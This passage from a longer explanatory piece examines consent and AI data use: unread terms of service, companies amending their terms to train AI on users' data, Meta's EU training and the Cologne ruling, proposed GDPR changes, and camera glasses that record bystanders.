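Older people did only slightly better. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, repeated the experiment in 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time the terms required a kidney or other "redundant organ", and 83.4% accepted. In a 2019 Pew survey, 65% of Americans over 50 said they read privacy policies, but 77.6% of the volunteers in this experiment skipped NameDrop's privacy policy.

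Volunteers knew they were trying out a new site for researchers and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they may have taken less care than usual. But the tracking data came from ordinary shoppers who did not know anyone would study their reading, and they read even less. People will apparently read something if it is short and in front of them. In a test by Nili Steinfeld, which Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, almost 80% of people who had only a link to a policy ticked the box without opening it, while those who saw a 451-word statement on the screen spent close to a minute on it.

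Suppose ChatGPT's terms of use and privacy policy total 6,000 words, about half the length of NameDrop's. Adults typically read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so a careful reader would need 20 to 34 minutes to read them before sending a first message. Each further thousand words, such as a separate policy on permitted uses, would add three to six minutes. A user who finished would still not know everything. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of six American AI developers in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) and found that the policies often left out essential information about what the companies did with data.

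### Can standard terms be fair if nobody reads them?

Defenders of standard terms have known for decades that customers don't read them. A company can't negotiate separately with millions of users, and a single contract saves everyone money. Defenders argue that a few careful readers, the seller's reputation and the courts can protect other customers from unfair clauses.

Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde developed the argument about careful readers in 1979. They argued that if enough buyers compare terms, and sellers can't tell these buyers from the rest, sellers will offer everyone good terms to avoid losing the buyers who compare. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned similarly in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* in 1996, when he enforced a licence that came inside a box of software. He thought competition between sellers protected consumers better than judges rewriting contracts.

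The theory needs more readers than anyone has found. In one of Schwartz and Wilde's examples, about prices, a third of buyers had to be informed. Two readers in 1,000 is less than a hundredth of that share. In an early version of their study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) calculated that a software company would do better to lose every customer who read the licence than to add a single favourable term offering maintenance and support. They thought this would probably hold even with ten times as many readers.

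AI companies can also separate careful customers from careless ones, which the theory assumes they can't do. OpenAI, for instance, promises business customers that it won't train on their data by default, while individual users have to find a setting to turn training off. When a company's lawyers read the terms and get a better deal for the company, that doesn't help a student using the free version. The setting also lets the few individuals who care protect themselves, but that removes their reason to leave, and so removes the pressure on OpenAI to change the default.

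Reputation probably restrains companies more than the few customers who read the terms. Bakos and colleagues cite a study of 647 software licences in which almost all favoured the seller more than the law's default rules did, but not all went as far as the law allowed. Something other than the two readers in 1,000 must have restrained those companies. Reporters and campaigners may read the terms on everyone else's behalf, and some companies have backed down after bad publicity about AI clauses. But reputation works best when customers can see what went wrong. A buyer discovers a harsh refund policy when she asks for her money back, but she can't tell that an employee read her conversation or that it became training data.

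American courts can refuse to enforce a clause that is "unconscionable", which usually means the company imposed it unfairly and its content is extremely one-sided. In 2007 a California court struck out a clause on this ground in a mobile phone contract that barred customers from suing as a group. Four years later, in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, the US Supreme Court stopped California from applying such a rule to arbitration agreements. A customer with a $30 complaint now often has to bring it alone, so few people do, and courts get fewer chances to examine the other clauses. European consumers are better protected, because under a 1993 directive an unfair standard term does not bind them and consumer groups can challenge it on their behalf.

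Standard terms are still worth enforcing for ordinary matters such as payment and delivery, where most people would accept a reasonable rule if asked. But the arguments for enforcing these terms don't depend on the customer knowing what she accepted, so they don't support a company's claim that she chose to let it train AI on her conversations.

### What AI companies put in their terms

The terms of consumer AI services differ in detail, but four kinds of clause are common.

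King and colleagues found that all six developers they examined (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) appeared to train on users' chats by default. Some kept the chats indefinitely. The training data could include uploaded files and sensitive details such as health information, and at four of the companies it appeared to include children's chats. Several companies offer an opt-out, but OpenAI's applies only to new conversations. Withdrawing is much harder than agreeing, because users can't remove their old chats from a model that has already learned from them.

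Employees or contractors may read chatbot conversations to check quality or look for abuse. Google has warned users of its Gemini apps not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It has kept reviewed chats for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user deletes their history. Many people treat a chatbot as a private notebook, so this is perhaps the clause that would surprise them most.

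OpenAI's terms for American consumers have required arbitration and barred group lawsuits. New users could opt out by filling in a form within 30 days of opening an account, but they had to read the terms within that time to learn that they could.

Under OpenAI's terms, users promise that they have all the rights, licences and permissions needed for whatever they enter. This is sensible when a user uploads a novel or a colleague's spreadsheet. The promise also covers a photograph of a stranger in a supermarket queue, and users who have never opened the terms will not know they have made that promise.

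## May a company change its terms to use people's data for AI?

A company usually may, but changing its terms rarely means that people have consented. An American company can generally change its terms for data it collects later if it gives users fair warning. It takes a bigger legal risk if it quietly applies the new terms to data it already holds. In Europe, a company can't get consent to AI training just by changing its terms, but it may not need consent. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has trained AI on Europeans' public posts since May 2025 on the legal basis of "legitimate interests" rather than consent, and the main legal challenges have so far failed.

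### How the change works

Most terms of service let the company amend them. When the company wants to use data in a new way, it posts a new version or emails its users, names a date, and treats anyone who keeps using the service after that date as having agreed. If there is a setting for AI training, it is usually on until the user turns it off. Companies have a motive to change their terms because many of them, according to the National Law Review, hold large amounts of customer data that could help train AI but collected it under older policies that may not allow this.

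American courts don't always enforce changed terms. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a phone company had posted a new contract on its website without telling Joe Douglas, who went on using the service for four years. The Ninth Circuit held that the new contract did not bind him, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for new terms. A company has a stronger case if it notifies customers by email or pop-up. In Europe, under the 1993 directive on unfair terms, a clause may be unfair if it lets a company alter a contract without a valid reason stated in the contract.

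A change of terms that binds the user as a contract still falls well short of valid consent. Suppose a woman has posted family photographs on a site for 15 years and receives an email about its new privacy policy. She may never open it, and if she stays on the site, it is probably because her friends are there. A setting that allows AI training by default is also hard to distinguish from a pre-ticked box, which the EU's Court of Justice rejected as a form of consent in *Planet49* (2019).

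Withdrawing consent is an even bigger problem. The privacy regulator in Hamburg, where Meta has an office, warned in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025) that a later objection affects only future training. A European company with a default-on switch therefore needs a legal basis other than consent, and the switch is an opt-out.

### Five companies that changed their terms

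In August 2023, users of the video-call service Zoom noticed that its terms let it use customers' content for purposes including "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing". Zoom first added a promise not to train on calls without the customer's consent. But the customer was the account holder, so a host could have agreed for everyone on the call, and a guest who objected could only leave. Within days, Zoom said it would not use audio, video, chat or similar content to train its own or anyone else's models.

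In June 2024, Adobe, which makes Photoshop, showed users a pop-up they had to accept before they could keep working. In it, Adobe said it might access their content "through both automated and manual methods". Designers feared that the company would train its image generator on unpublished or confidential work. Adobe replied that it had never trained generative AI on customers' content. That month, it rewrote the terms to rule this out, except for work that people submit to its stock-image marketplace.

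The file-sharing service WeTransfer had a similar dispute in July 2025. Its new terms would have let it use people's files to "improve performance of machine learning models that enhance our content moderation process". After complaints, WeTransfer deleted the passage before it took effect and said it did not use customers' files to train AI.

In September 2025 LinkedIn announced that it would train generative AI on the profiles and public posts of members in Europe, Britain, Canada and Hong Kong. A setting called "Data for Generative AI Improvement" was on unless members turned it off. LinkedIn had paused a similar plan in Britain the year before, after the ICO raised concerns. This time the Dutch privacy regulator urged members to opt out before the deadline, but LinkedIn went ahead in November.

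Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had not trained on consumers' chats by default. In August 2025 it asked them to accept new terms by a deadline in the autumn. The pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and, in smaller print, a switch, already on, to "allow the use of your chats and coding sessions" for training. With the switch on, Anthropic could keep the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change covered new and resumed chats, but not old chats left untouched, and business customers were exempt. Anthropic also went ahead with its change.

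Anthropic made everyone respond, which is better than treating silence as agreement. But a user who pressed "Accept" without noticing the switch agreed to the contract and to training with the same click, which would not count as consent in Europe.

Bad publicity evidently gets companies to change the wording of their terms quickly, but it has done less to stop training that a company wants to do. Adobe and WeTransfer gave up little because, by their own accounts, they were not training on the files anyway. Zoom gave up more, but it sold largely to businesses that could move to a rival. LinkedIn can risk annoying its members because those who leave lose their professional contacts.

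### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

In February 2024 the FTC warned companies that it might be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms or privacy policy, according to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024). This description would mostly not apply to a company that emails everyone and uses only new data. VentureBeat described the warning as late, since Google had already changed its own policy in July 2023.

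The FTC has applied this principle for about 20 years. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' data, then rented it to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC objected that the company had applied the new policy to data from people who had relied on the old one. In 2012 the agency finalised a settlement with Facebook, which it had accused of making information public that users had chosen to keep private. In 2023 it acted against 1Health, a DNA-testing company that had widened its right to share customers' data without telling people who had already sent in samples.

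The FTC can also demand more than a corrected policy. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage app, delete facial recognition models that the company had built from users' pictures. Such an order would be a serious threat to an AI developer. However, the agency does not appear to have brought a case against any company for quietly changing its terms to train AI. Its warning was a blog post, which isn't legally binding, and individuals can't sue under the FTC's statute, so for now enforcement depends on the agency's willingness to act.

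### Meta's first attempt in Europe

Meta told Ireland's privacy regulator in March 2024 that it planned to train its language models on public posts by adults, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). The Irish regulator takes the lead on Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. In June, Meta emailed users about a new privacy policy that would take effect on the 26th. Users could object, but Meta had hidden the form so well that media outlets published step-by-step guides to finding it, according to *AI hot mess* by the law professor Pesch (2025).

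The Austrian privacy group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to regulators in 11 countries. It argued that Meta should ask for consent and that the company's commercial interest could not outweigh everyone's right to privacy. It also objected that the policy covered non-public data and gave people no effective way to have their data forgotten. Meta soon said it would use only public content. On 14 June it agreed to pause its AI plans for Europe at the Irish regulator's request. *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that the company was "disappointed" because regulators had known of the plan since March.

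The Irish regulator then asked the EDPB for an opinion that would apply across Europe. The EDPB replied in December 2024 that legitimate interests can justify training an AI model, but only if the developer passes the same three-step test as a shop that films its customers. The outcome varies case by case and depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used for training. A developer can improve its chances by, for example, removing names or letting people opt out without giving a reason.

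The EDPB also said that a finished model is not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the developer has to show that the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant. If the model was trained unlawfully, a regulator can fine the developer and, in the worst case, order it to delete the model.

In April 2025 Meta returned with a revised plan to train its AI on adults' public posts and their conversations with its AI assistant. At the Irish regulator's urging, it notified every user again, gave them more time to object and simplified the objection form. Noyb threatened an injunction and a class action. The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet, 2025) pointed out that the Court of Justice had already stopped Meta from relying on legitimate interests for personalised advertising, partly because users could not reasonably expect their data to be used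 that way. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Meta called noyb's arguments "wrong on the facts and the law". Meta began training on 27 May.

### The Cologne ruling

Four days earlier, a court in Cologne had refused to stop it. A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia had applied for an emergency injunction, and the judges worked through the same three steps, which BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* sets out:

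1. Meta had a legitimate interest, because it wanted to build a conversational assistant and was about to begin. A commercial interest is enough.
2. Meta needed the posts. The court accepted its argument that alternatives such as anonymised data would produce an "inferior product".
3. Users' rights did not outweigh Meta's interest. The posts were already public, Meta would strip out direct identifiers, and people could object or make their posts private.

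The Cologne judges were generous to Meta in the second step. They considered only equally suitable alternatives, and almost nothing is as suitable as a huge collection of real conversations. In the Kmart case, by contrast, the Australian privacy commissioner refused to limit the comparison to alternatives that worked as well as face scanning.

On the third step, the court held that anyone who posted after 26 June 2024 could expect Meta to train AI on their posts, because Meta had announced that it would. This reasoning is nearly circular, since a company can create the expectation by announcing its plan. It also assumes that people noticed the announcement. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the judges doubted that a general reference in a privacy policy would be enough, because people usually overlook them.

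The court could not establish that users had expected their older posts to be used for AI. It thought the chance to object was enough protection, and it gave weight to the EU's ambition, stated in the AI Act, to lead the world in trustworthy AI. But a person who stopped using Facebook in 2015 may have left hundreds of public posts there and may no longer read the email account she signed up with, so she will probably never see the objection form.

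Bystanders are even worse off. If a friend posts a public photograph of the woman, she can't object to Meta's using it, whether or not she has an account. Pesch points out that Meta had no procedure for this. The court acknowledged the gap but considered the intrusion slight and any specific harm unlikely. Meta removes identifiers but doesn't blur faces in photographs, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. It excludes private messages unless somebody in the chat shares them with its AI, so one person in a group can hand over what the others wrote.

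The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The judges reasoned that people who reveal such things about themselves in a public post have made them public. If the post is about somebody else, the judges thought the ban on using sensitive data would apply only once that person asked Meta to remove the data. They were unsure enough to say they would put this question to the Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial.

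Pesch strongly criticises the judges for relying on informal statements by a Meta manager and on a one-page announcement that the Irish regulator had issued the night before the hearing. She also reports that they reversed the view they had expressed in court. Her account of the hearing comes from two people who were there, one of them on the consumer organisation's side, so it deserves some caution. Her more serious point, about bystanders, doesn't depend on their accounts.

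### What has happened since

The Hamburg regulator had started his own urgent case against Meta but dropped it after the ruling. He told Computer Weekly that he still thought the training should stop and expected the Court of Justice to decide in the end. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein dismissed another application because the Dutch foundation that brought it had waited too long. The court did not rule on whether the training was lawful.

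On 16 March, the Irish regulator made what was probably the most important decision of 2026, ruling on one of noyb's original complaints. noyb lists the case as "Lost". Two days later, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI for several breaches of the GDPR. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* sums up the record in its title as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". Opponents have delayed AI training in Europe and improved the notices, but they have not established that companies must ask people first. Europe's highest court has not yet considered the question.

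Brazil was stricter at first but ended with a similar result. In July 2024 its data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended the part of Meta's new privacy policy that allowed AI training and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply. Its concerns were Meta's legal basis, unclear information, obstacles for people who wanted to object, and the use of children's data. The ANPD lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form and open it to people without accounts, and exclude data from under-18s for the time being. Meta could still use adults' data by default unless they objected.

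### Would too few people say yes?

Companies prefer opt-out because they expect most people to do nothing. They argue that under opt-in, the few who agreed would supply too little data and would not be representative of everyone else. Meta said in 2024 that it needed Europeans' posts so that its AI would reflect their "languages, geography and cultural references", according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. An assistant trained mostly on American posts might well misunderstand Slovenian humor.

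The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data* reports Schrems's reply that Meta has about 400 million users in Europe and that agreement from 10% of them (40 million people) would be plenty for learning the languages. Meta might not reach that number. In a survey of 1,000 German users that noyb (2025) commissioned, only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI. If users across Europe felt the same, about 28 million would agree.

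That is still a great many people, but they would be thinly spread. Estonia has about 1.3 million inhabitants, so even if all of them had accounts, 7% would be only roughly 90,000 people. Opt-in would therefore hurt most in the small languages that the companies say they want to serve. But Meta could offer people something in return for agreeing, or license books and newspapers, and it has not shown publicly how much worse its models would be. An opt-out sample is also biased, because it leaves out the people who care most about privacy.

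None of the companies in these disputes appears to have published its opt-out rate. *Meta’s AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (MLex, 2025) reports that 66% of users in the German survey said they did not want Meta to use their data, and 27% did not know about the plan. Noyb had an interest in the result, but a neutral pollster would have to find a very different one to show that most users agree. If everyone who objected had opted out, Meta would have lost most of its German data, but it presumably expected far fewer to do so.

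Experience elsewhere supports that guess. In England, patients can stop the health service from sharing their records for research and planning, and only about one in 20 has done so. Many of the others are probably content to share their records, but some don't know they can refuse. An opt-out rate doesn't distinguish between these groups, so a low rate would be poor evidence that users agree with AI training.

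### The proposal to rewrite the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed settling the argument by law, with a new Article 88c of the GDPR. It would state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The EU's data protection bodies supported the idea in February 2026, provided it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026).

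The member states changed their minds more than once. Their April draft rejected the article. In May they restored the idea in a weaker form, as Tar and Newman reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026). By the summer it appeared only in a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede a law's binding articles. Technology companies complained in their *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this gave them too little certainty. On 21 October the Council of the EU agreed a position that restored a full article, now numbered 88bis.

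According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), companies would not need consent to train AI on personal data under the Council's text, but they would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights. The training material could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers. People would have the right to object whatever legal basis the company used.

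Noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and argues in *AI* (2026) that it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. That goes too far if the weighing of interests is still required, as Cornelißen says it is. Noyb's criticism of the safeguards is stronger. The Council's text keeps the GDPR's existing right to object, which people can generally use only for reasons related to their own situation and which a company can override on compelling grounds. The Commission had originally proposed an unconditional right, so the Council's version protects people less on this point.

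Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to the AI provision during the negotiations, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the whole package, though noyb counts Germany among the package's supporters. Germany had pushed harder than any other country for looser rules and wanted to exempt some companies from the GDPR altogether, so its vote was hardly a defence of consent.

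The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and cannot negotiate with the member states until then. Its two lead negotiators are working through more than 1,500 amendments and disagree about the basic aim. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she will accept no compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use the data.

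## Can the wearer of AI glasses agree on behalf of everyone nearby?

The wearer cannot agree on behalf of the people nearby. He accepts the manufacturer's terms only for himself, and the people he films have not agreed to anything. Manufacturers mostly deal with this by asking him to be considerate and putting a small light on the frame. In a 2026 survey in China, most respondents thought the light was not enough, whether they answered as wearers or as bystanders. Some courts and schools have now banned the glasses, but the broadest restrictions are still proposals.

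### What the buyer's agreement covers

If a man in a supermarket queue is wearing Meta's glasses, the company's terms may limit his rights, but they can't take away those of the woman in front of him. Consent under the GDPR is also personal. A parent can give it for a young child, and an adult can authorise someone to act for her, but the woman doesn't authorise the man to consent for her by standing near him in a queue.

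Meta advises wearers to stop recording anyone who objects and to switch the glasses off in places such as changing rooms and doctors' surgeries. This advice is sensible, but it relies on wearers to ask for consent, and they have the least interest in being refused. It also lets Meta blame the wearer for any misuse, an argument the company made to a court in Amsterdam in November 2026, according to *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

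European law doesn't let a company pass on all of its responsibility in this way. The GDPR's exemption for household activity may cover the man's own filming, but under Recital 18 it does not extend to companies that provide the means for it. Once the woman's image reaches Meta's servers, Meta needs its own legal basis for using it. Nobody asked for her consent, so Meta would have to rely on another basis, such as legitimate interests.

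The man loses the exemption if he publishes the recording. The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), warned in September 2026 that wearers usually may not simply share footage in which other people are recognisable, according to Dagblad010's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026). The woman would still have to find the video and then the man. EenVandaag's *Wat als je 'stiekem' gefilmd blijkt door een camerabril?* (2026), a Dutch broadcaster's guide for people in her position, warns that their options are limited.

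### From the queue to a human reviewer

A recording made with Meta's glasses can travel a long way from the supermarket:

1. The man presses a button on the frame or speaks to the assistant. A small LED on the front lights up while the camera is working. If he covers the LED, the camera won't work and the assistant asks him to uncover it, as Carleton University explains.
2. An ordinary photo or video goes to his phone. A question to the assistant, such as "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?", makes the glasses take a picture, which can go to Meta's servers.
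3. An AI model interprets the picture, and he hears the answer.
4. Meta may use the picture to train its AI. Somebody then has to look at it and describe what it shows, so that the model can learn from the description.

The second step can happen by accident. Wearers once had to tell the assistant to "look" before it would take a picture, but an update removed that requirement. The virtual reality news site UploadVR points out that this made the glasses more useful but also much more likely to take an unintended picture after mishearing something as "Hey Meta". In the United States and Canada, wearers can also hold a continuous conversation with the assistant, and the glasses may then send video.

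The fourth step became public in late February 2026, when the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published interviews with workers at Sama, a Nairobi contractor that labelled footage for Meta. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said (Fortune, 2026). Others described seeing people have sex, use the toilet and type in card details. The workers could see faces and had no way to flag footage that seemed to show someone who hadn't agreed to it, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*. These are workers' accounts, and nobody has published figures on how much of the footage was intimate.

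Meta replied that its privacy policy mentions review by outside contractors, according to nss magazine. TechRadar also says the policy warns buyers that the glasses share images and videos with the company. This partly answers buyers' objections, though few will have read the policy. A wearer's partner or a visitor to his home had no reason to read the policy for somebody else's glasses, so Meta's reply does not answer their objections.

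Accounts differ on how much choice buyers had. Fortune says the footage came from users who opted in to sharing data for AI training. WeeTracker's *Meta's Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* (2026) reports the newspapers' finding that users cannot switch off the collection that comes with the AI feature. Both may be partly right, since wearers can avoid sending pictures to the assistant by not using it. In either case, the people around them have no setting to change.

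Buyers in the United States have brought a class action against Meta for false advertising, because it marketed the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". Bystanders can't easily bring the same claim, because they didn't buy the glasses and Meta made them no promises. They need a law that protects people from being recorded, whoever owns the camera. The Dutch campaigners who are suing Meta rely on such a law.

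The British and Kenyan privacy regulators also began asking questions. Meta ended its contract with Sama within two months, and on 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama disputed. Naftali Wambalo, a labour organiser, called the decision retaliation against workers who had spoken out. Ending the contract does not in itself make anyone's footage more private, because another contractor can do the same work.

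### What bystanders want and what wearers will do

Wearers could in principle solve much of the problem by asking people first. To test how willing they are, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 525 people in mainland China for *Mind the Gap*, 293 as bystanders and 232 as wearers. Each person considered six scenes: a street, a shopping mall, a work meeting, a hospital, a private party and a gym. Bystanders rated on a seven-point scale how much information and protection they wanted, and wearers rated how much they would provide.

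The gap was widest in the gym, where the wearer was recording a workout among strangers:

| What bystanders wanted more than wearers would give | Gap in the gym, in points out of seven |
|---|---|
| Control over sharing of the recording | 1.04 |
| Information about what the wearer recorded | 0.98 |
| A request for consent beforehand | 0.81 |
| A notification | 0.71 |
| Information about the purpose | 0.58 |

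Gaps of about a point are noticeable but not huge. Across all six scenes together, wearers and bystanders differed significantly on only two of the ten measures, so they agree about more than the paper's title suggests, but those two measures were sharing and prior consent. Wearers were less willing to let bystanders decide than bystanders wanted, though they were about as willing to explain themselves as bystanders wanted.

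Wearers also rated the reasonableness of filming in the gym at 4.17 on average, just above the midpoint of the scale. Their answers varied widely, so many must have thought it unreasonable. They rated filming travel companions in the street higher, at 5.92.

In the study, more bystanders said they would avoid the camera (52% to 80%, depending on the scene) than said they would ask the wearer to stop (26% to 51%). In most scenes just 10% to 15% would simply accept the recording, but this rose to 35% in the work meeting, where objecting to a colleague may be awkward. A wearer who follows Meta's advice and waits for a complaint will therefore miss many people who mind, because they will turn away without saying anything.

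These are predictions, and people may be more passive in practice. The "wearers" included potential buyers, and fewer than a quarter of the group had ever used such glasses. Wang and colleagues recruited the wearers from enthusiasts' groups and the bystanders from university mailing lists, so part of the gap may come from comparing two different kinds of people. More than 80% of the sample had a degree. Still, greater familiarity with the glasses may not close the gap, because wearers who knew them better worried less about privacy, while bystanders worried about the same amount however much they knew.

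### Whether people notice the light

Only 41.3% of the bystanders in the study, and 35.3% of the wearers, thought an indicator light was sufficient. Both groups raised similar objections. About four in ten said the light was too small and easy to miss, and more than a third said it couldn't be seen in bright surroundings. Many also said that people who don't know the product wouldn't understand the light, or that the wearer could cover it.

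The participants gave opinions about the light, but their answers don't show how many people notice it in practice. They had also just looked at photographs showing where the light is and what it means, so they knew more about it than a stranger in a queue would. Researchers could easily test this directly by sending a wearer through a crowd and asking people afterwards whether they had noticed anything. Until someone does, the claim that the light is inadequate rests on people's judgement and common sense, which both support it. The Dutch regulator also concluded that the light does not inform people well enough.

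Meta's block on covered lights stops careless wearers, but a determined one can get round it. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported on a hobbyist who disabled the light for about $60. A better light or a sound would help in ordinary use. In the survey, 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers favoured a sound, and phones sold in South Korea already make a shutter noise when they take a picture. But the idea of glasses that talk while filming was unpopular among the 20 people Wang and colleagues interviewed in more depth, and one user called it "so awkward".

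Even if everyone noticed the light, the woman could not tell from it whether the man was saving a video, asking about the price of coffee or sending her picture to a contractor. The larger problem is that noticing the light would not let her stop him. One of the users in the interviews asked, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?"

### Ways for a bystander to refuse

Engineers have proposed many ways to let bystanders stop the recording. Wang and colleagues interviewed ten researchers and designers and ten users of camera glasses, and asked them to rate 12 of these proposals. One was a system that sends a permission request to the phone of each person in view. Users gave it 5.8 out of seven for protecting privacy but 2.6 for convenience. One user said that at a tourist site he might have to negotiate with a hundred people, and would miss the moment he wanted to film.

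A system that switches cameras off in sensitive places such as changing rooms scored highest for protection, with 6.8 from the researchers and 6.0 from the users. Bystanders don't have to do anything, but satellite positioning can't distinguish between floors of a building, so the system might confuse a changing room with the café above it. Twenty people are too few for the exact scores to mean much.

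In *BLINDSPOT*, Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025) built a system that lets bystanders signal a refusal themselves, and ran it on an ordinary smartphone. The software finds each face in the video, follows it from frame to frame and checks for a signal. If it detects one, it checks that the signal came from close to that face, so that a stranger can't easily signal on someone else's behalf. It then blurs the face before the phone stores or transmits the video, without needing to identify the person.

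A bystander can signal in three ways:

| Signal | What she needs | Range | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiping a hand across her face | Nothing | Up to 3 metres | Lowest accuracy, and heavy work for the processor |
| A coded flashing light | A cheap LED badge | Medium | She has to wear the badge |
| A radio tag | An ultra-wideband tag, which is more expensive | Longest | About two seconds' delay |

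The hand signal takes effect fast enough, in about 160 milliseconds, but its range is a serious limit. Two people approaching each other, each walking at 1.4 metres a second, cover the last three metres between them in just over one second. In that time the woman would have to notice the glasses, realise they were recording and make the gesture, and the camera might already have filmed her from further away. The radio tag works at a greater distance and in any light, but at 30 frames a second, a two-second delay could leave her face clearly visible in about 60 frames.

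The gesture also works only if the manufacturer has installed software that responds to it, and no rule requires Meta or anyone else to do so. The software would blur her face, but the glasses would still record her voice.

BLINDSPOT is an opt-out system because it shows a bystander's face until they signal otherwise. Reversing that default would help more than making the signal faster. If glasses blurred every face until the person agreed, bystanders who didn't want to be shown wouldn't have to do anything, and the gesture would mean "yes". Constant blurring would drain the battery faster, though, and one user told Wang and colleagues that her current glasses could record only four 10-minute videos before the battery died.

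### Doorbells and meeting recorders

Two other products let one person accept terms for a device that records many people. Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, introduced a feature called Familiar Faces in the United States in December 2025. A homeowner who turns it on can name regular visitors, and the doorbell then announces who is at the door. It has to analyse the face of everyone who comes within view, including a courier who has never heard of the feature. Ring does not offer it in Illinois, where the law requires written consent for facial data.

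Unlike glasses, a doorbell camera stays in one place, so a neighbour knows where it is and whom to ask about it, though asking doesn't always work. The Dutch regulator received 370 complaints and 702 tips about private doorbell and security cameras in 2024, 20% more than the year before, according to the trade magazine Security Management. The reports cover cameras in general, most of which don't recognise faces. The regulator wants manufacturers to sell doorbells with privacy settings already switched on, which would help people who never speak to the owner.

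Otter makes software that joins online meetings, records them and transcribes them. Its privacy policy asks users to make sure they have permission from the other people on the call. Justin Brewer, a Californian who did not have an Otter account, sued the company in August 2025. He alleged that Otter had recorded his conversation without his consent, used such recordings to train its AI, and passed its own legal duty on to its customers.

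The arrangement resembles Meta's, but consent would be much easier to get in a meeting. The software has a list of who is on the call and could prompt each person to click "yes" before it starts, whereas glasses have no list of the people in a supermarket.

### Where people may not wear the glasses

Several authorities have stopped waiting for a technical solution. The Express Tribune's *Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026), a Reuters report from 19 November, covers most of the rules below. ABC News' *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026) covers the California bill.

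| Place | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York State courts | Visitors must hand over glasses that can record video or audio | In force since 20 July |
| Courts in England and Wales | Ban on Meta's glasses, under existing limits on filming | In force |
| Schools in Oslo | Ban on smart glasses | In force since August |
| Norway | Temporary ban in selected public places | Announced on 5 October; needs parliament's approval |
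| Australian government workplaces | Possible ban on glasses with cameras | Minister requested advice in September |
| Netherlands | Regulator's advice not to buy | Not binding; separate court ruling due in December |
| European Union | Report on "social acceptability" for the EDPB | Commissioned; no specific legislation proposed |
| California | Penalties for secret recording in places such as changing rooms | Vetoed by the governor |

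The bans already in force apply to places that had good reasons to restrict cameras before glasses had them, and that have staff who can enforce a rule. British cinemas, which worry about piracy, are introducing restrictions for much the same reasons. California's bill was also narrow, covering only places that people generally consider private, but the governor still rejected it.

Norway's proposal, a temporary ban on AI glasses, is the most ambitious. The government is considering it for places where privacy matters most, such as clinics, gyms with changing rooms, schools and playgrounds, and may add concerts, parks, beaches, museums and shopping centres. It has also promised an expert group to advise on permanent national rules (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller*, 2026). Torgeir Micaelsen, the minister responsible, says a temporary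 ban would allow time for an "informed debate".

Under the proposed ban, Norwegians could still use AI glasses privately and film people who consented, according to The Express Tribune's *Norway to propose temporary ban on AI glasses in some public places* (2026). That rule is fair for two friends on a bench, but on a crowded beach it could amount to a complete ban, because the wearer would need everyone in view to agree.

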